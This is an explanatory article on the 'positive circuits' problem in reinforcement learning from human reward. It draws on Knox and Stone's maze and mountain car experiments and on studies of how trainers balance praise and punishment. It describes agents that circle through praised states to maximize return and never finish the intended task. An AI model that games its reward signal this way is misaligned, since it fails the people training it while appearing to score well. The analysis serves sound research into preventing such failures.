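# Positive reward circuits: why agents trained on human praise can loop instead of finishing

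## Why an agent praised at every step may never finish its task

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numbers that score its actions. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance, but in some systems a person, the trainer, watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. Trainers tend to reward more than they punish. An agent that adds up reward over a long future can then get more of it by circling through situations that have brought praise than by finishing its task, because finishing ends the praise. This is called the positive circuits problem.

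In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) recruited people online to train a simulated robot in a 30-cell maze, asking them to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible". The shortest route takes 19 steps of about 0.8 seconds each. The trainers could give feedback however they liked, and one obvious way is to reward each step that brings the robot closer to the water. Suppose a trainer does this and lets most wrong steps go unpunished. After a minute or so, the robot will have collected a lot of reward in one stretch of the maze. If its program counts distant reward as fully as near reward, the highest-scoring plan is to keep walking in circles there, because reaching the water would bring one more burst of praise and then, by the program's calculation, no further reward.

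Knox and Stone named this problem "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) calls it "positive reward cycles".

### What the agent adds up

A state is the agent's situation, here the maze cell the robot occupies. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here move up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall leaves the robot in the same cell. A policy assigns an action to every state. Each action in each state earns a reward, a number that may be negative, and learning means finding a policy that earns a lot of reward over time. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process (MDP).

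The usual way to make "a lot of reward over time" exact is the return. Write r₀ for the reward of the current step, r₁ for the next one, and so on. Then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the agent's designer picks. At γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, and the agent is myopic, meaning it takes whichever action earns the most immediate reward. At γ = 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as the next one. An agent with γ near 1 is a long-horizon agent. For values in between, Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it had about 100 steps left, and an agent with γ = 0.9 as if it had about 10.

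When the only reward comes at the goal, a discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. If the agent is also rewarded for steps along the way, it can gain by taking longer, because each extra step adds reward.

How the task ends matters just as much. The maze is an episodic task, which means it stops at certain states, called absorbing states. Murphy defines an absorbing state as one that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. It can be a goal, like the water, or a failure, like a pit. In practice, the robot goes back to the start and the trainer keeps pressing keys in a new episode, but the agent credits none of this later reward to the actions that reached the water. In a continuing task, which has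 no such cutoff, later reward counts toward everything that came before it, discounted by γ.

To compare returns, the agent needs a reward for every action in every state, but a human trainer presses keys only occasionally, slightly late, and only in response to what the robot does. Knox and Stone's agent therefore uses the key presses to learn a human reward model, which predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any state. A press of the reward key counts as +1 and a press of the punishment key as −1, and trainers can press faster to give a stronger signal. To allow for reaction time, the program credits each press to what the robot was doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, then moves the model's prediction for that action toward the new signal. The planning part of the program treats the model's output exactly as it would treat a programmer's scoring rule, and it searches for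 the policy with the highest return under the current model. This return-maximizing policy is called "MDP-optimal" in the papers.

As a result, the agent plans around praise that the trainer has not given yet and might never give. The predicted reward for a loop through well-praised cells is the same on the thirtieth lap as on the first, even though a real trainer would have lost patience long before then.

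### Return and task performance

An agent can be judged by its return or by its task performance, which is how well it does what the trainer wants. In the maze, task performance means how few steps the agent needs to reach the water. The trainer decides what the task is. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give the example of Tetris, where one trainer might want the agent to clear as many lines as possible and another might want the blocks piled up at the far right. The agent has only its history of states and actions and the reward signals, not the trainer's intention, so if a policy with a high return never reaches the water, the agent can't tell that anything is wrong.

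The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in an experiment by Knox and Stone, though the designer hopes they will move together. The experiment used the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car sits between two hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of one of them. Nineteen people had trained such a car in an earlier study, which produced 19 models of human reward. Knox and Stone froze these models and let a new agent learn from each one at 15 different values of γ, so that for each model only γ changed. Every run lasted 4,000 episodes, and each episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

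As γ rose, the agents collected more predicted human reward per episode but did worse at the task. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car uses up its 400 steps without reaching the top. Yet all 19 gave more reward per episode than with γ = 0. Between these extremes, losses in performance roughly matched gains in reward, although Knox and Stone judged this pattern by eye. This happens because an episode that never reaches the top is long, and when a model predicts mostly positive reward, longer episodes collect more of it.

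The rewards here are predictions from a model, so no live trainer reacts to the car's behavior. The 19 people had also trained a myopic agent, so their way of rewarding may have suited a myopic agent best, a concern Knox and Stone raise themselves. Both points limit what we can conclude about live training at high γ, but they don't affect the narrower finding that an agent's return can keep rising while its behavior gets worse by its trainer's standards.

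### Positive circuits

A positive circuit is a repeatable sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state and earns net positive reward each round. Individual steps may still earn negative reward.

Any task with fixed, predictable moves has a circuit if the agent can return to some state repeatedly. The smallest circuit is a single action, such as a robot pushing against a wall and staying where it is. If the human reward model predicts even a slightly positive reward for that push, perhaps because a late key press was credited to the wrong action, then pushing against the wall is a positive circuit. In a task like the mountain car, where position and speed vary smoothly, the agent will seldom return to exactly the same state, but it can keep returning to nearly the same ones, with the same effect. Researchers had already found such loops in hand-written rewards, for instance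 for a simulated bicycle. Knox and Stone connected them with human trainers and with tasks that end.

The first case is γ = 1, the conventional choice for episodic tasks with a goal and the one programmers normally use for both the maze and the mountain car. It is harmless with the scoring rules they normally write, such as −1 for every step and 0 for the step that reaches the goal. Under that rule, every loop lowers the agent's total reward, and the losses stop when the episode ends.

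If there is a positive circuit with an average reward of 0.5 per step, an agent that stays on it forever has an infinite return, because the sum 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + … grows without limit. An agent that goes to the goal has a finite return, because it earns a finite number of rewards on the way, then the reward for arriving, then 0 forever. No finite goal reward can change this. Even if the trainer gave a million points for reaching the goal, an agent on the circuit would pass that total after about two million steps and keep earning more.

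At γ = 1, any positive circuit the agent can reach has an infinite return, however small its reward. A loop worth 0.01 per round has the same infinite return as a loop worth 10 per round.

### How much the goal would have to add

For γ below 1 the sums are finite, and one can ask what reward at the goal would be enough. Let the loop and the route to the goal both earn r per step, and let the step that reaches the goal earn an extra reward G on top of its r. Put the agent one step from the goal. If it finishes, it earns

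r + G

and nothing afterwards. If it turns away and loops for ever, it earns

r + γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = r/(1 − γ).

Finishing pays only when r + G is larger than r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r from both sides gives the condition

G > γr/(1 − γ),

and solving the same inequality for γ gives

γ < G/(G + r).

The condition does not depend on how far away the goal is. From n steps away, the return from finishing exceeds the return from looping by γⁿ⁻¹ × [G − γr/(1 − γ)]. Since γⁿ⁻¹ is positive for any γ above 0, distance shrinks the difference but never changes its sign. So if finishing gives no higher return than looping at the last step, it gives no higher return from the start either.

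The quantity γ/(1 − γ) has a plain meaning. It is the number of further steps of praise, after discounting, that the agent gives up when the episode ends. The goal has to buy those steps out at r apiece. With r = 0.5 the prices are these:

| γ | Steps of praise given up, γ/(1 − γ) | Extra reward the goal must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | about 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 |
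| 1 | unlimited | no finite amount is enough |

Knox and Stone work the case of γ = 0.99 and 0.5 per step and get a return of about 50 for the loop, which is the 49.5 of the table plus the 0.5 for the current step. (Their paper of 2012 prints the same sum as 100, a slip that the later article corrects.)

Each key press is worth 1, and only presses within about a second can count toward the step that reaches the water. At γ = 0.7 the trainer needs one or two extra presses there, and at γ = 0.9 about five, which an excited person may well manage. At γ = 0.99 the trainer needs fifty, and even fifty would not be enough the first time, because the model moves only part of the way toward each new signal. The trainers also had no reason to try, since nobody had told them what number a press stood for. The other form of the condition gives the designer a limit on γ. If a person will give about five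 extra presses at the goal, then with r = 0.5 the agent will finish only if γ is below 5/5.5, or about 0.91.

Praising the correct route more than a loop may not be enough to make the agent finish. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each of the 19 correct steps in the maze, while some loop near the start earns 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, the whole route is worth about 17.4 from the start and the loop is worth 50. The loop is worth more despite earning half as much per step because the route ends after 19 steps, while the loop can continue indefinitely.

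### A corridor in which the trainer punishes mistakes

An agent can learn to loop even when its trainer punishes wrong moves. Suppose the agent is in a straight corridor with the goal at one end, and the trainer presses the reward key after every step forward and the punishment key after about every second step back. The reward model will learn values of roughly +1 for a step toward the goal and −0.5 for a step back. These values look right because the better-rewarded action in every cell is the correct one.

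However, stepping back gives a reward of −0.5 and stepping forward again gives +1, so the two steps form a positive circuit with a net gain of 0.5 per round. At high γ, the return-maximizing policy is to walk straight to the cell next to the goal, since each step on the way earns +1, and then step back and forth in front of the goal forever.

Starting from the cell next to the goal, the first round of the shuffle returns γ − 0.5, and each later round returns γ² times the one before, for a total of (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). Finishing earns 1 and then nothing. At γ = 0.99 the shuffle is worth about 24.6, so the trainer would have to add more than about 23.6 at the goal to make finishing the better option. At γ = 0.9 the shuffle is worth about 2.1, and the bonus would have to exceed about 1.1. At γ = 0.7 it is worth only about 0.4, so the agent finishes without a bonus. The two options are equal at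 a γ of about 0.82.

The corridor example extends to any grid maze. Every move that is not blocked by a wall takes the robot exactly one step closer to the water or one step farther away, so any loop back to the starting cell contains as many steps away as steps toward. If the trainer gives a fixed reward for each step closer and a fixed punishment for each step farther, every loop earns net positive reward when the reward is even slightly larger than the punishment, and no loop does otherwise. With −1 for a step back, for example, a round in the corridor nets zero at γ = 1 and less than zero at any lower γ.

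### Three conditions that must hold together

An agent fails this way only if the loop has net positive reward, the horizon is long, and finishing the task stops the reward. In the corridor, removing any one of these conditions makes the agent finish.

An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it ignores what it could earn later by looping. In the last cell, it compares +1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back and walks to the goal. This is the argument for making an agent myopic, though the corridor doesn't require full myopia, since any γ under 0.82 would work there. However, the safe value depends on the rewards, which the designer cannot know in advance.

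If reaching the goal doesn't end the reward, the agent loses nothing by finishing. Suppose the robot returns to the start of the corridor when it reaches the goal, and the praise it earns after restarting counts toward the return of the step that reached the goal. An agent that always walks forward then earns +1 on every step, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, against about 24.6 for the shuffle. If the loop and the route earned the same reward per step, restarting would produce only a tie, and any extra reward at the goal would make finishing better. This is an argument for treating the task as continuing, where a trainer's general generosity, a constant added to every reward, favors no policy over another.

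An agent gains nothing by circling if no loop gives it net positive reward, so proposals to change the reward values aim to remove the loops that do. The designer has the least control over this condition. The designer picks γ and decides what happens at the goal, but each loop's net reward depends on how trainers use the two keys. A trainer can punish the robot when it starts to circle and change its behavior within a few steps, but this punishes only the loop the trainer has just seen, and the robot moves to another with net positive reward. Knox and Stone suspected that giving reward so that no loop has a positive total "may be severely unnatural for a trainer", and they found at least one positive circuit in most of the reward models their trainers had produced in the maze.

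## How often real trainers' rewards produce such loops

Whether a loop earns net positive reward depends on the trainer's balance of praise and punishment. Researchers have counted both signals in several experiments, and in most, people praised more than they punished.

### Trainers praise more than they punish

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. The participants could teach only by using the mouse to send the robot a number between −1 and +1, whenever they liked. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short web page about the study, all but one succeeded in teaching the task. The program used γ = 0.75, at which the agent loses only about three steps of praise by ending an episode.

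According to Knox and Stone's account of the study, 16 of the 18 participants sent more positive signals than negative ones in the first quarter of the session. Over the whole session, positive signals made up 69.8% on average. The first-quarter figure is more telling because Sophie was performing at its worst then. A surplus of praise over the whole session could simply mean that the teaching worked, since an agent gets more praise as it improves.

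Knox and Stone added up the value of each trainer's rewards and punishments in two of Knox's earlier experiments, in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught the mountain car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other, a mountain car trainer, gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear 10 lines a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one line. Even these eight trainers gave more reward than punishment.

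People praised a robot that was doing badly for several reasons. Some of Sophie's teachers said in interviews that they thought positive feedback would be better for learning, and many may have treated the robot as a pupil who needed encouragement. Fifteen of the 18 also directed a reward at an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up next. The learning program could not recognize hints, so it credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done.

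How much positive reward exceeds negative reward depends partly on what the interface lets people express. In one version of the game from Thomaz and Breazeal's later experiments, participants could direct a reward at the robot itself as well as at the kitchen in general. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing their article, reports that this evened out the amounts of positive and negative reward. If that is right, some of the surplus of positive reward in the original game was encouragement that participants had no other way to express.

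A larger study also found that trainers lean toward praise. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 online training sessions by how the trainer responded to correct and wrong actions. In 125 sessions the trainer was "reward-focused", responding to more than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones. In 93 the trainer was "balanced", responding to more than half of both. In only 6 was the trainer "punishment-focused", punishing most wrong actions and not responding to most correct ones. In the other 3 the trainer rarely responded at all.

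So a good part of the surplus consists of mistakes that trainers ignore. For an agent that adds up reward, ignoring a mistake is almost as bad as praising it. The program in Knox and Stone's maze updates its reward model at every step, even when the trainer hasn't pressed a key, so it scores a step without feedback as 0. In the corridor example, a reward-focused trainer teaches the agent that a step forward is worth close to +1 and a step back close to 0. Stepping back and forth then earns almost 1 per round, compared with 0.5 when the trainer punished every second mistake.

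Balanced trainers can produce loops too. Suppose a trainer rewards nine out of ten correct steps and punishes six out of ten wrong ones, which fits the definition of balanced. The model will learn averages of about +0.9 and −0.6, so each round in the corridor will net 0.3. The net reward stops being positive only if the trainer punishes wrong steps at least as reliably as they reward correct ones. Some of the 93 balanced trainers may have done that, but the definition doesn't require it.

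These sessions don't measure loops directly. In the model that Loftin and colleagues used, the agent observes a situation, takes one action and gets a response or none, so it has no sequence of steps to repeat. Their counts show how people give praise, but testing how a long-horizon agent responds to that praise requires a task with many connected steps.

### Nineteen recorded trainers, replayed at every horizon

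The mountain car experiment used such a task. Its 19 people had trained a car run by TAMER, an earlier program by Knox and Stone. TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, which amounts to γ = 0. For each person, Knox and Stone built a reward model from the log of the first 20 episodes of the third training run. They then had a new agent learn from the finished model at each γ, as described earlier, and judged it by the last 500 of its 4,000 episodes.

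At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, hardly better than the complete failure at γ = 1. For 16 of the models, every γ that produced the worst possible driving also produced more predicted reward per episode than any γ that produced better driving. The other three models deviated from this pattern by 15% or less.

Low performance with high reward is what a loop would cause, but other failures could look the same in the totals. To check, Knox and Stone watched the agents that learned from five of the models at γ = 1. Each one kept returning to roughly the same states until the episode hit its limit of 400 steps. (Their later article in one place attributes this circling to agents with γ = 0, where it evidently means γ = 1.)

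At γ = 1 the cars drove well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, then quickly fell to the worst possible performance and stayed there. Presumably an agent needs many episodes to learn how much an endless loop is worth, and until then the route to the top looks better. A designer who tested such a car for a few hundred episodes could easily conclude that it had learned the task.

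The reward models for the mountain car may have been more positive than the trainers' own feedback, because they learned only from moments when the trainer had sent a signal. If a trainer gave no signal after a mistake, that silence did not pull the prediction toward 0, so praise for similar moments could raise the predicted reward for that mistake.

The choice of learning algorithm matters less. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, the results would hold for any algorithm that learns the return-maximizing policy. Knox and Stone concede that at values in between, a better algorithm might have found policies with more reward per episode, so the exact γ at which each model's car begins to fail is somewhat uncertain.

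Because each person's model was tested with every value of γ, differences between people cannot explain the result. But the trainers had only worked with a myopic car, and they might have started to punish one that rocked back and forth in the valley for 400 steps. The result therefore applies most directly to a designer who records people's feedback with one γ and reuses it with a higher one. Learning how people respond to a long-horizon agent would require having them train one.

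### Forty-two live trainers in the maze

Knox and Stone did this with the 30-cell maze. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly gave each one a robot with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers watched video instructions, steered the robot themselves and did a practice session before the one that counted. On the screen, wheel tracks led back to the robot's previous cell, and its eyes pointed in the direction of its last move.

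The session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps (four minutes at 0.8 seconds per step). Five trips by the shortest route take 95 steps, so a trainer could lose about two thirds of the 300 steps to mistakes and still finish.

Unlike the mountain car agents, the robot planned almost perfectly. Its program recomputed the value of all 30 cells about 40 times during each step, so its behavior lagged only a few steps behind the return-maximizing policy. When the robot failed to reach the water, Knox and Stone could attribute the failure to its objective.

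The researchers recruited 10 people for each γ and then removed those who had taken part before, mistyped their ID, left an incomplete log or given almost no feedback. This left 42 trainers. Performance got worse as γ increased. The researchers used Fisher's exact test to compare how many robots reached the water all five times under different values of γ. The test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if γ made no difference. They found p = 0.4444 between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7, p = 0.0325 between 0 and 0.9, and p = 0.0006 between 0 and 1.

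The success rates appear only in a chart, but only one set of counts fits both the group sizes and these p-values. Knox and Stone also searched each trainer's finished reward model for positive circuits. They could look for exact loops with a positive total reward because the robot in the maze returns to exactly the same cell, and they report how many models in each group had none.

| γ | Trainers | Reward models with a positive circuit | Robots that reached the water all five times |
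|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 5 | no test reported |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Positive circuits existed at every γ, in 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%). They were most common at γ = 0, where every trainer produced at least one and every robot finished anyway. γ affected whether the robot had a reason to follow them. At least six robots at γ = 0.7 and at least three at γ = 0.9 finished all five trips with a reward model that contained a circuit. This fits the earlier calculation of how much reward a trainer must give for finishing to outweigh a circuit. Some trainers will give that much at γ = 0.7 or 0.9, but none can at γ = 1.

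The figure of 35 in 42 describes what the robots would do at γ = 1 with their reward models from the end of training. A trainer may have removed the last positive circuit, or created the first one, a few steps before the session ended. The count is therefore a better measure of how easily people's rewards produce loops than of how long each robot spent in one.

Two other percentages have been published for the same experiment. The overview in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* gives 86.6%, which does not match the detailed count in the same article. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone write that 66.7% of trainers created a positive circuit, but that is the share who gave more positive than negative reward.

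All 28 trainers in that share created a positive circuit, as did seven of the 14 others. The seven who avoided circuits had all given less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment. Giving slightly more punishment than praise was therefore not enough, probably because trainers punish the mistakes they happen to see, while a loop can form in any part of the maze they neglect. The robot can take four actions in each of 30 cells, so the trainer would have to get the balance right across 120 combinations.

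Praise and failure also went together within each group. Knox and Stone divided each trainer's total positive reward by their total negative reward. At every γ, a threshold ratio separated the robots that never reached the water, whose trainers had higher ratios, from those that reached it at least once. The threshold was lower at each higher γ, so robots with longer horizons failed at lower ratios of praise to punishment. Positive reward loops explain why the worst-performing robots received the most praise relative to punishment, which would otherwise be odd.

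Some of this link could run in the opposite direction. A robot stuck in a loop makes some correct moves on every lap, and a trainer who rewards each correct move will keep praising it. In that case, a high ratio would lead to failure, and failure would also raise the ratio. Both effects depend on the loop, but the lines alone aren't enough to tell how much of the failure was due to the trainer's original generosity. Knox and Stone also drew the lines after seeing the results, in groups of seven to ten people.

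The small groups matter for the success rates too. Three comparisons use the same ten trainers at γ = 0, and a simple correction for this triples each p-value. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 remains significant, at about 0.002, but the p-value for 0 versus 0.9 becomes about 0.10, so that difference is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. The experiment therefore shows a clear difference between the two extremes, but not where between them the problem begins.

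Of the eight trainers removed from the analysis, six had been assigned to γ = 0.99 or γ = 1, and none to γ = 0. Three of the eight had given too little feedback, though the papers don't report their γ. If they gave up because their robot would not respond, removing them hid some failures at high γ.

A later run of the maze suggests how much results vary between groups of workers. Knox and Stone made the task continuing, which cannot affect a robot with γ = 0, so the 20 trainers in the γ = 0 group repeated the original condition. They had a lower success rate than the first ten. The gap was not significant (p = 0.289), and Knox and Stone attribute it to chance or to a less capable group of workers.

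Every trainer in these comparisons was a paid online worker who had two keys, four minutes and the same maze. With only two keys, trainers could mark the goal as special only by pressing faster. A different maze would offer different loops, and people training their own robot at home might put more thought into it. Knox and Stone warn that other key values, instructions or algorithms might lead to "qualitatively different results".

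### Whether trainers adapt to a long-horizon agent

In the maze, people changed their rewards when the agent started to loop, which the mountain car experiment could not show. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave mostly positive reward, in line with the earlier Tetris and mountain car records. At γ = 0.7, five of eight gave mostly positive reward, two gave mostly negative reward and one gave equal amounts, which roughly matches what Thomaz and Breazeal saw at 0.75. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers gave mainly negative reward, which no earlier study had reported.

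Knox and Stone measured the trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between γ and the ratio of positive to negative reward was −0.54 for all 42 trainers, and −0.76 for those whose robot reached the water at least once. They suspect that a high γ filters out the generous trainers, because their robots never reach the goal, and that it puts pressure on the rest to become harsher.

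Filtering can explain only the second correlation, which leaves out the failures. The first includes everybody, and Knox and Stone assigned trainers to robots at random, so the groups should have started out about equally generous and the difference between them must have arisen during training. One trainer, whose robot had γ = 0.9, said in a survey afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key had any effect.

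This trainer's complaint makes sense given how the robot learns. Once the robot is circling through praised cells, more praise on the loop makes it more attractive. Withholding praise works slowly because each lap without feedback moves the predicted reward part of the way toward 0 without making it negative, and at γ = 1 any positive total gives an infinite return. Only punishment can make the loop's total negative.

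A shift toward punishment does not prove that people changed their standards, however. A trainer who always rewards correct steps and punishes wrong ones will punish more when the robot makes more mistakes, and a robot with a high γ makes many. The ratio of reward to punishment would then fall even though the trainer still responded to each step in the same way. The reward model would still contain the loops, because they depend on the reward for each step, not on how often the robot takes it.

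MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether a trainer gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended on what the learner was currently doing (its policy). This contradicts the assumption behind the objection, that people judge a decision only by the behavior they want to teach. Since people respond differently to the same action as the agent changes, some of the shift in the maze was probably a real change in how trainers rewarded. The experiment did not vary γ, though, so it doesn't show how much of the shift this explains.

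The trainers' adaptation was usually not enough. Of the 14 trainers whose robot used γ = 0.99 or γ = 1, ten still had at least one positive circuit in their reward model when the session ended. At γ = 1, only one robot in seven completed its five trips. The trainers who removed every circuit had to punish far more than they praised, and Loftin and colleagues found that people rarely teach mainly through punishment when left to their own habits.

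## First view: the agent should count only the immediate reward

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, so the agent counts only the immediate reward and trainers don't have to punish every loop. Knox and Stone did this in TAMER, which they built four years before they described positive circuits. They originally ignored later reward because of how they interpreted a trainer's key press.

### Praise as a finished judgment

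A programmer's scoring rule usually records events. In Tetris, where pieces made of four blocks fall into a grid and every full row disappears, the rule might give one point per cleared row. A piece that covers a gap doesn't change the score when it lands, but it can reduce the points earned many moves later. An agent that learns from this score has to work out which earlier moves caused the lost points. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The standard solution is to add up future reward, so that points lost later lower the value of the move responsible.

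A person watching the same game can see at once that the gap will cause trouble, and can press the punishment key as the piece lands. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) designed their agent assuming that the trainer is "already taking each action's long-term implications into account". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added that an attentive trainer removes the hard part of credit assignment by giving feedback within a short window after the action, so the program only has to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

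If human reward already reflects an action's later consequences, an agent that adds up that reward counts the same consequences several times. Suppose each reward equals the action's true long-term value. An event k steps ahead is then included in the reward for the current action and for each of the next k actions. The sum therefore counts it k + 1 times, so an event ten steps away gets 11 times its proper weight. Key presses worth +1 or −1 are much cruder signals, but summing them causes the same problem if they already reflect future consequences.

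### What the agent learns at γ = 0

A long-horizon agent in a task with predictable moves values an action a in a state s as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (value of the best action in the next state),

where R is the human reward model's prediction. At γ = 0 the second term disappears and the value of an action is simply its predicted human reward. The agent has nothing further to compute once it has the model.

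Learning then becomes supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to examples with known answers. Each past action is an example, and the human reward credited to it is the answer. In the maze, every prediction starts at 0, and each update moves it about a fifth of the way to the signal. One press of the reward key for an action raises its prediction to 0.2, and a second press on the next visit raises it to 0.36. Knox and Stone point out that supervised learning also has a larger body of past research, including tools for choosing between models.

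Under this rule, rewards cannot add up around a loop, because the value of each action leaves out all later rewards. Only the order of the actions within each state matters. According to Knox and Stone, the agent behaves correctly by the trainer's standards if its model ranks every pair of actions in a state the same way the trainer would. A trainer who gives +1 for a step forward and +0.9 for a step back has still ranked them correctly, so even very generous trainers do no harm as long as they praise the right action most.

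A myopic agent can still walk in circles if its model ranks the wrong action highest in several cells, but the trainer can fix that quickly. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a wrong move and 0.2 for the right one. One punishment lowers the wrong move to 0.2 and a second lowers it to −0.04, so the agent then chooses the right move. Knox and Stone explain that TAMER usually needs no random exploration because the trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action until another one ranks higher, and the agent tries that one next.

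In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, the agent was clearing about 66 rows per game by its third game. They compared it with published programs that learned without a person. The one that improved fastest at first was clearing 5 rows per game by its third game, and it took 120 games to reach its peak of 50. Researchers have since used the same method to balance a pole on a cart and to play a simplified form of soccer. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) report that they also used it to teach a physical robot named Nexi to follow its trainer and to keep away from them.

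### Designers had already shortened the horizon

Knox and Stone collected the γ values from earlier projects in which people trained agents with reward. Some papers did not report the value, so Knox and Stone got it from the researchers by email. The oldest project was Cobot, a program that Isbell and colleagues ran in a text-based online community. Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen robot Sophie came next, followed by robots that Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, Suay and Chernova, and León and colleagues trained. Pilarski and colleagues had people train the controller of an artificial limb.

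The last column of the table gives γ/(1 − γ), the number of later steps of praise that count after discounting.

| Year | Researchers | Task | γ | Later steps that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Isbell and colleagues | continuing | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | Thomaz and Breazeal | episodic | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2008 | Knox and Stone (TAMER) | no difference at γ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | episodic | 0.9 | 9 |
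| 2011 | Suay and Chernova | continuing | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2011 | León and colleagues | continuing | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2011 | Pilarski and colleagues | continuing | 0.99 | 99 |

When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. It tended to be lower when the reward came from a person, but nobody had pointed this out or explained it. Presumably some designers tried several values and kept one that trained well.

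Positive circuits can explain only part of this, because reaching the goal ended the reward in just the two episodic projects. The designers of the other four projects may have chosen a short horizon because it makes learning easier. Knox and Stone call maximizing a myopic objective "profoundly easier" than maximizing a long-horizon one.

The value of 0.99 is less of an exception than it looks, because γ discounts by the step and steps differ in length between systems. If a step lasts d seconds, reward that arrives one second later has a weight of γ raised to the power 1/d. The artificial limb had steps of 5 milliseconds, or 200 per second, so the weight after one second was 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The maze had steps of 0.8 seconds, so the same γ leaves a weight of about 0.99 after one second.

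The 99 later steps in the table therefore last about half a second for the limb and about 79 seconds for the maze robot. To discount as steeply per second as the limb's controller, the maze robot would need a γ of about 0.2. The limb's controller looked ahead only slightly longer than a person's reaction time, so it belongs with the short-horizon systems. The table's other rows need the same conversion before anyone can compare them closely, because at γ = 0.75 a robot that takes five seconds per action looks much further ahead than one that takes half a second.

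### Why a moderate γ is hard to choose

A designer might prefer a compromise, such as γ = 0.7, which keeps some foresight. This lowers the extra reward the trainer must give at the goal to make finishing worthwhile, but some extra reward is still needed at every γ above 0. Whether the trainer provides it depends on how they give rewards.

The corridor from earlier makes the dependence exact. Let a step toward the goal earn 1 and a step back earn w, which may be negative. An agent in the last cell gets 1 if it finishes. If it steps back and forth forever, it gets (w + γ)/(1 − γ²). Finishing gives the higher return when

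γ² + γ < 1 − w, which means γ < (√(5 − 4w) − 1)/2.

| Reward for a step back (w) | What the trainer does with mistakes | The agent finishes if γ is below |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | punishes them as strongly as correct steps earn praise | 1 |
| −0.5 | punishes about half of them | 0.82 |
| 0 | ignores them | 0.62 |
| +0.5 | praises them half as much | 0.37 |
| +0.9 | praises them almost as much | 0.09 |

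Ignoring mistakes was the most common habit in the sessions that Loftin and colleagues classified. It puts the limit on γ at 0.62, below every value in the table of past projects except TAMER's. One extra press at the goal raises the limit to about 0.78. To use this limit, the designer would have to know how the trainer treats mistakes and how much extra praise they give at the goal, and usually knows neither when setting γ. At γ = 0 the agent finishes for any w below 1, so the trainer only has to prefer the right step.

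When programmers write the rewards, the choice of discount factor γ also depends on how those rewards are arranged. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a small example with two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². The agent prefers the right branch when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the left branch otherwise. A designer who tried 0.1 and 0.9 would see the same behavior twice and could wrongly assume that 0.5 produces it too.

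In one of their larger tests, an agent collected 40 rewards scattered over a grid. The best γ was 0.938 when the rewards lay close together and 0.969 when they were more spread out. The rewards were hand-written, so these values don't carry over to human trainers. A person's feedback is harder to predict than a programmer's layout, which would make γ even harder to tune.

### What the trainer has to supply

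At γ = 0, a trainer cannot teach a goal by rewarding only its achievement. If the trainer in the maze presses the reward key only when the robot reaches the water, the model learns to predict reward for the last step and almost none for the others, so in most cells the robot has no reason to prefer one direction. The trainer's feedback has to rank the directions correctly in every cell the robot visits. A long-horizon agent could work out the route from one rule, such as −1 for each step until it arrives.

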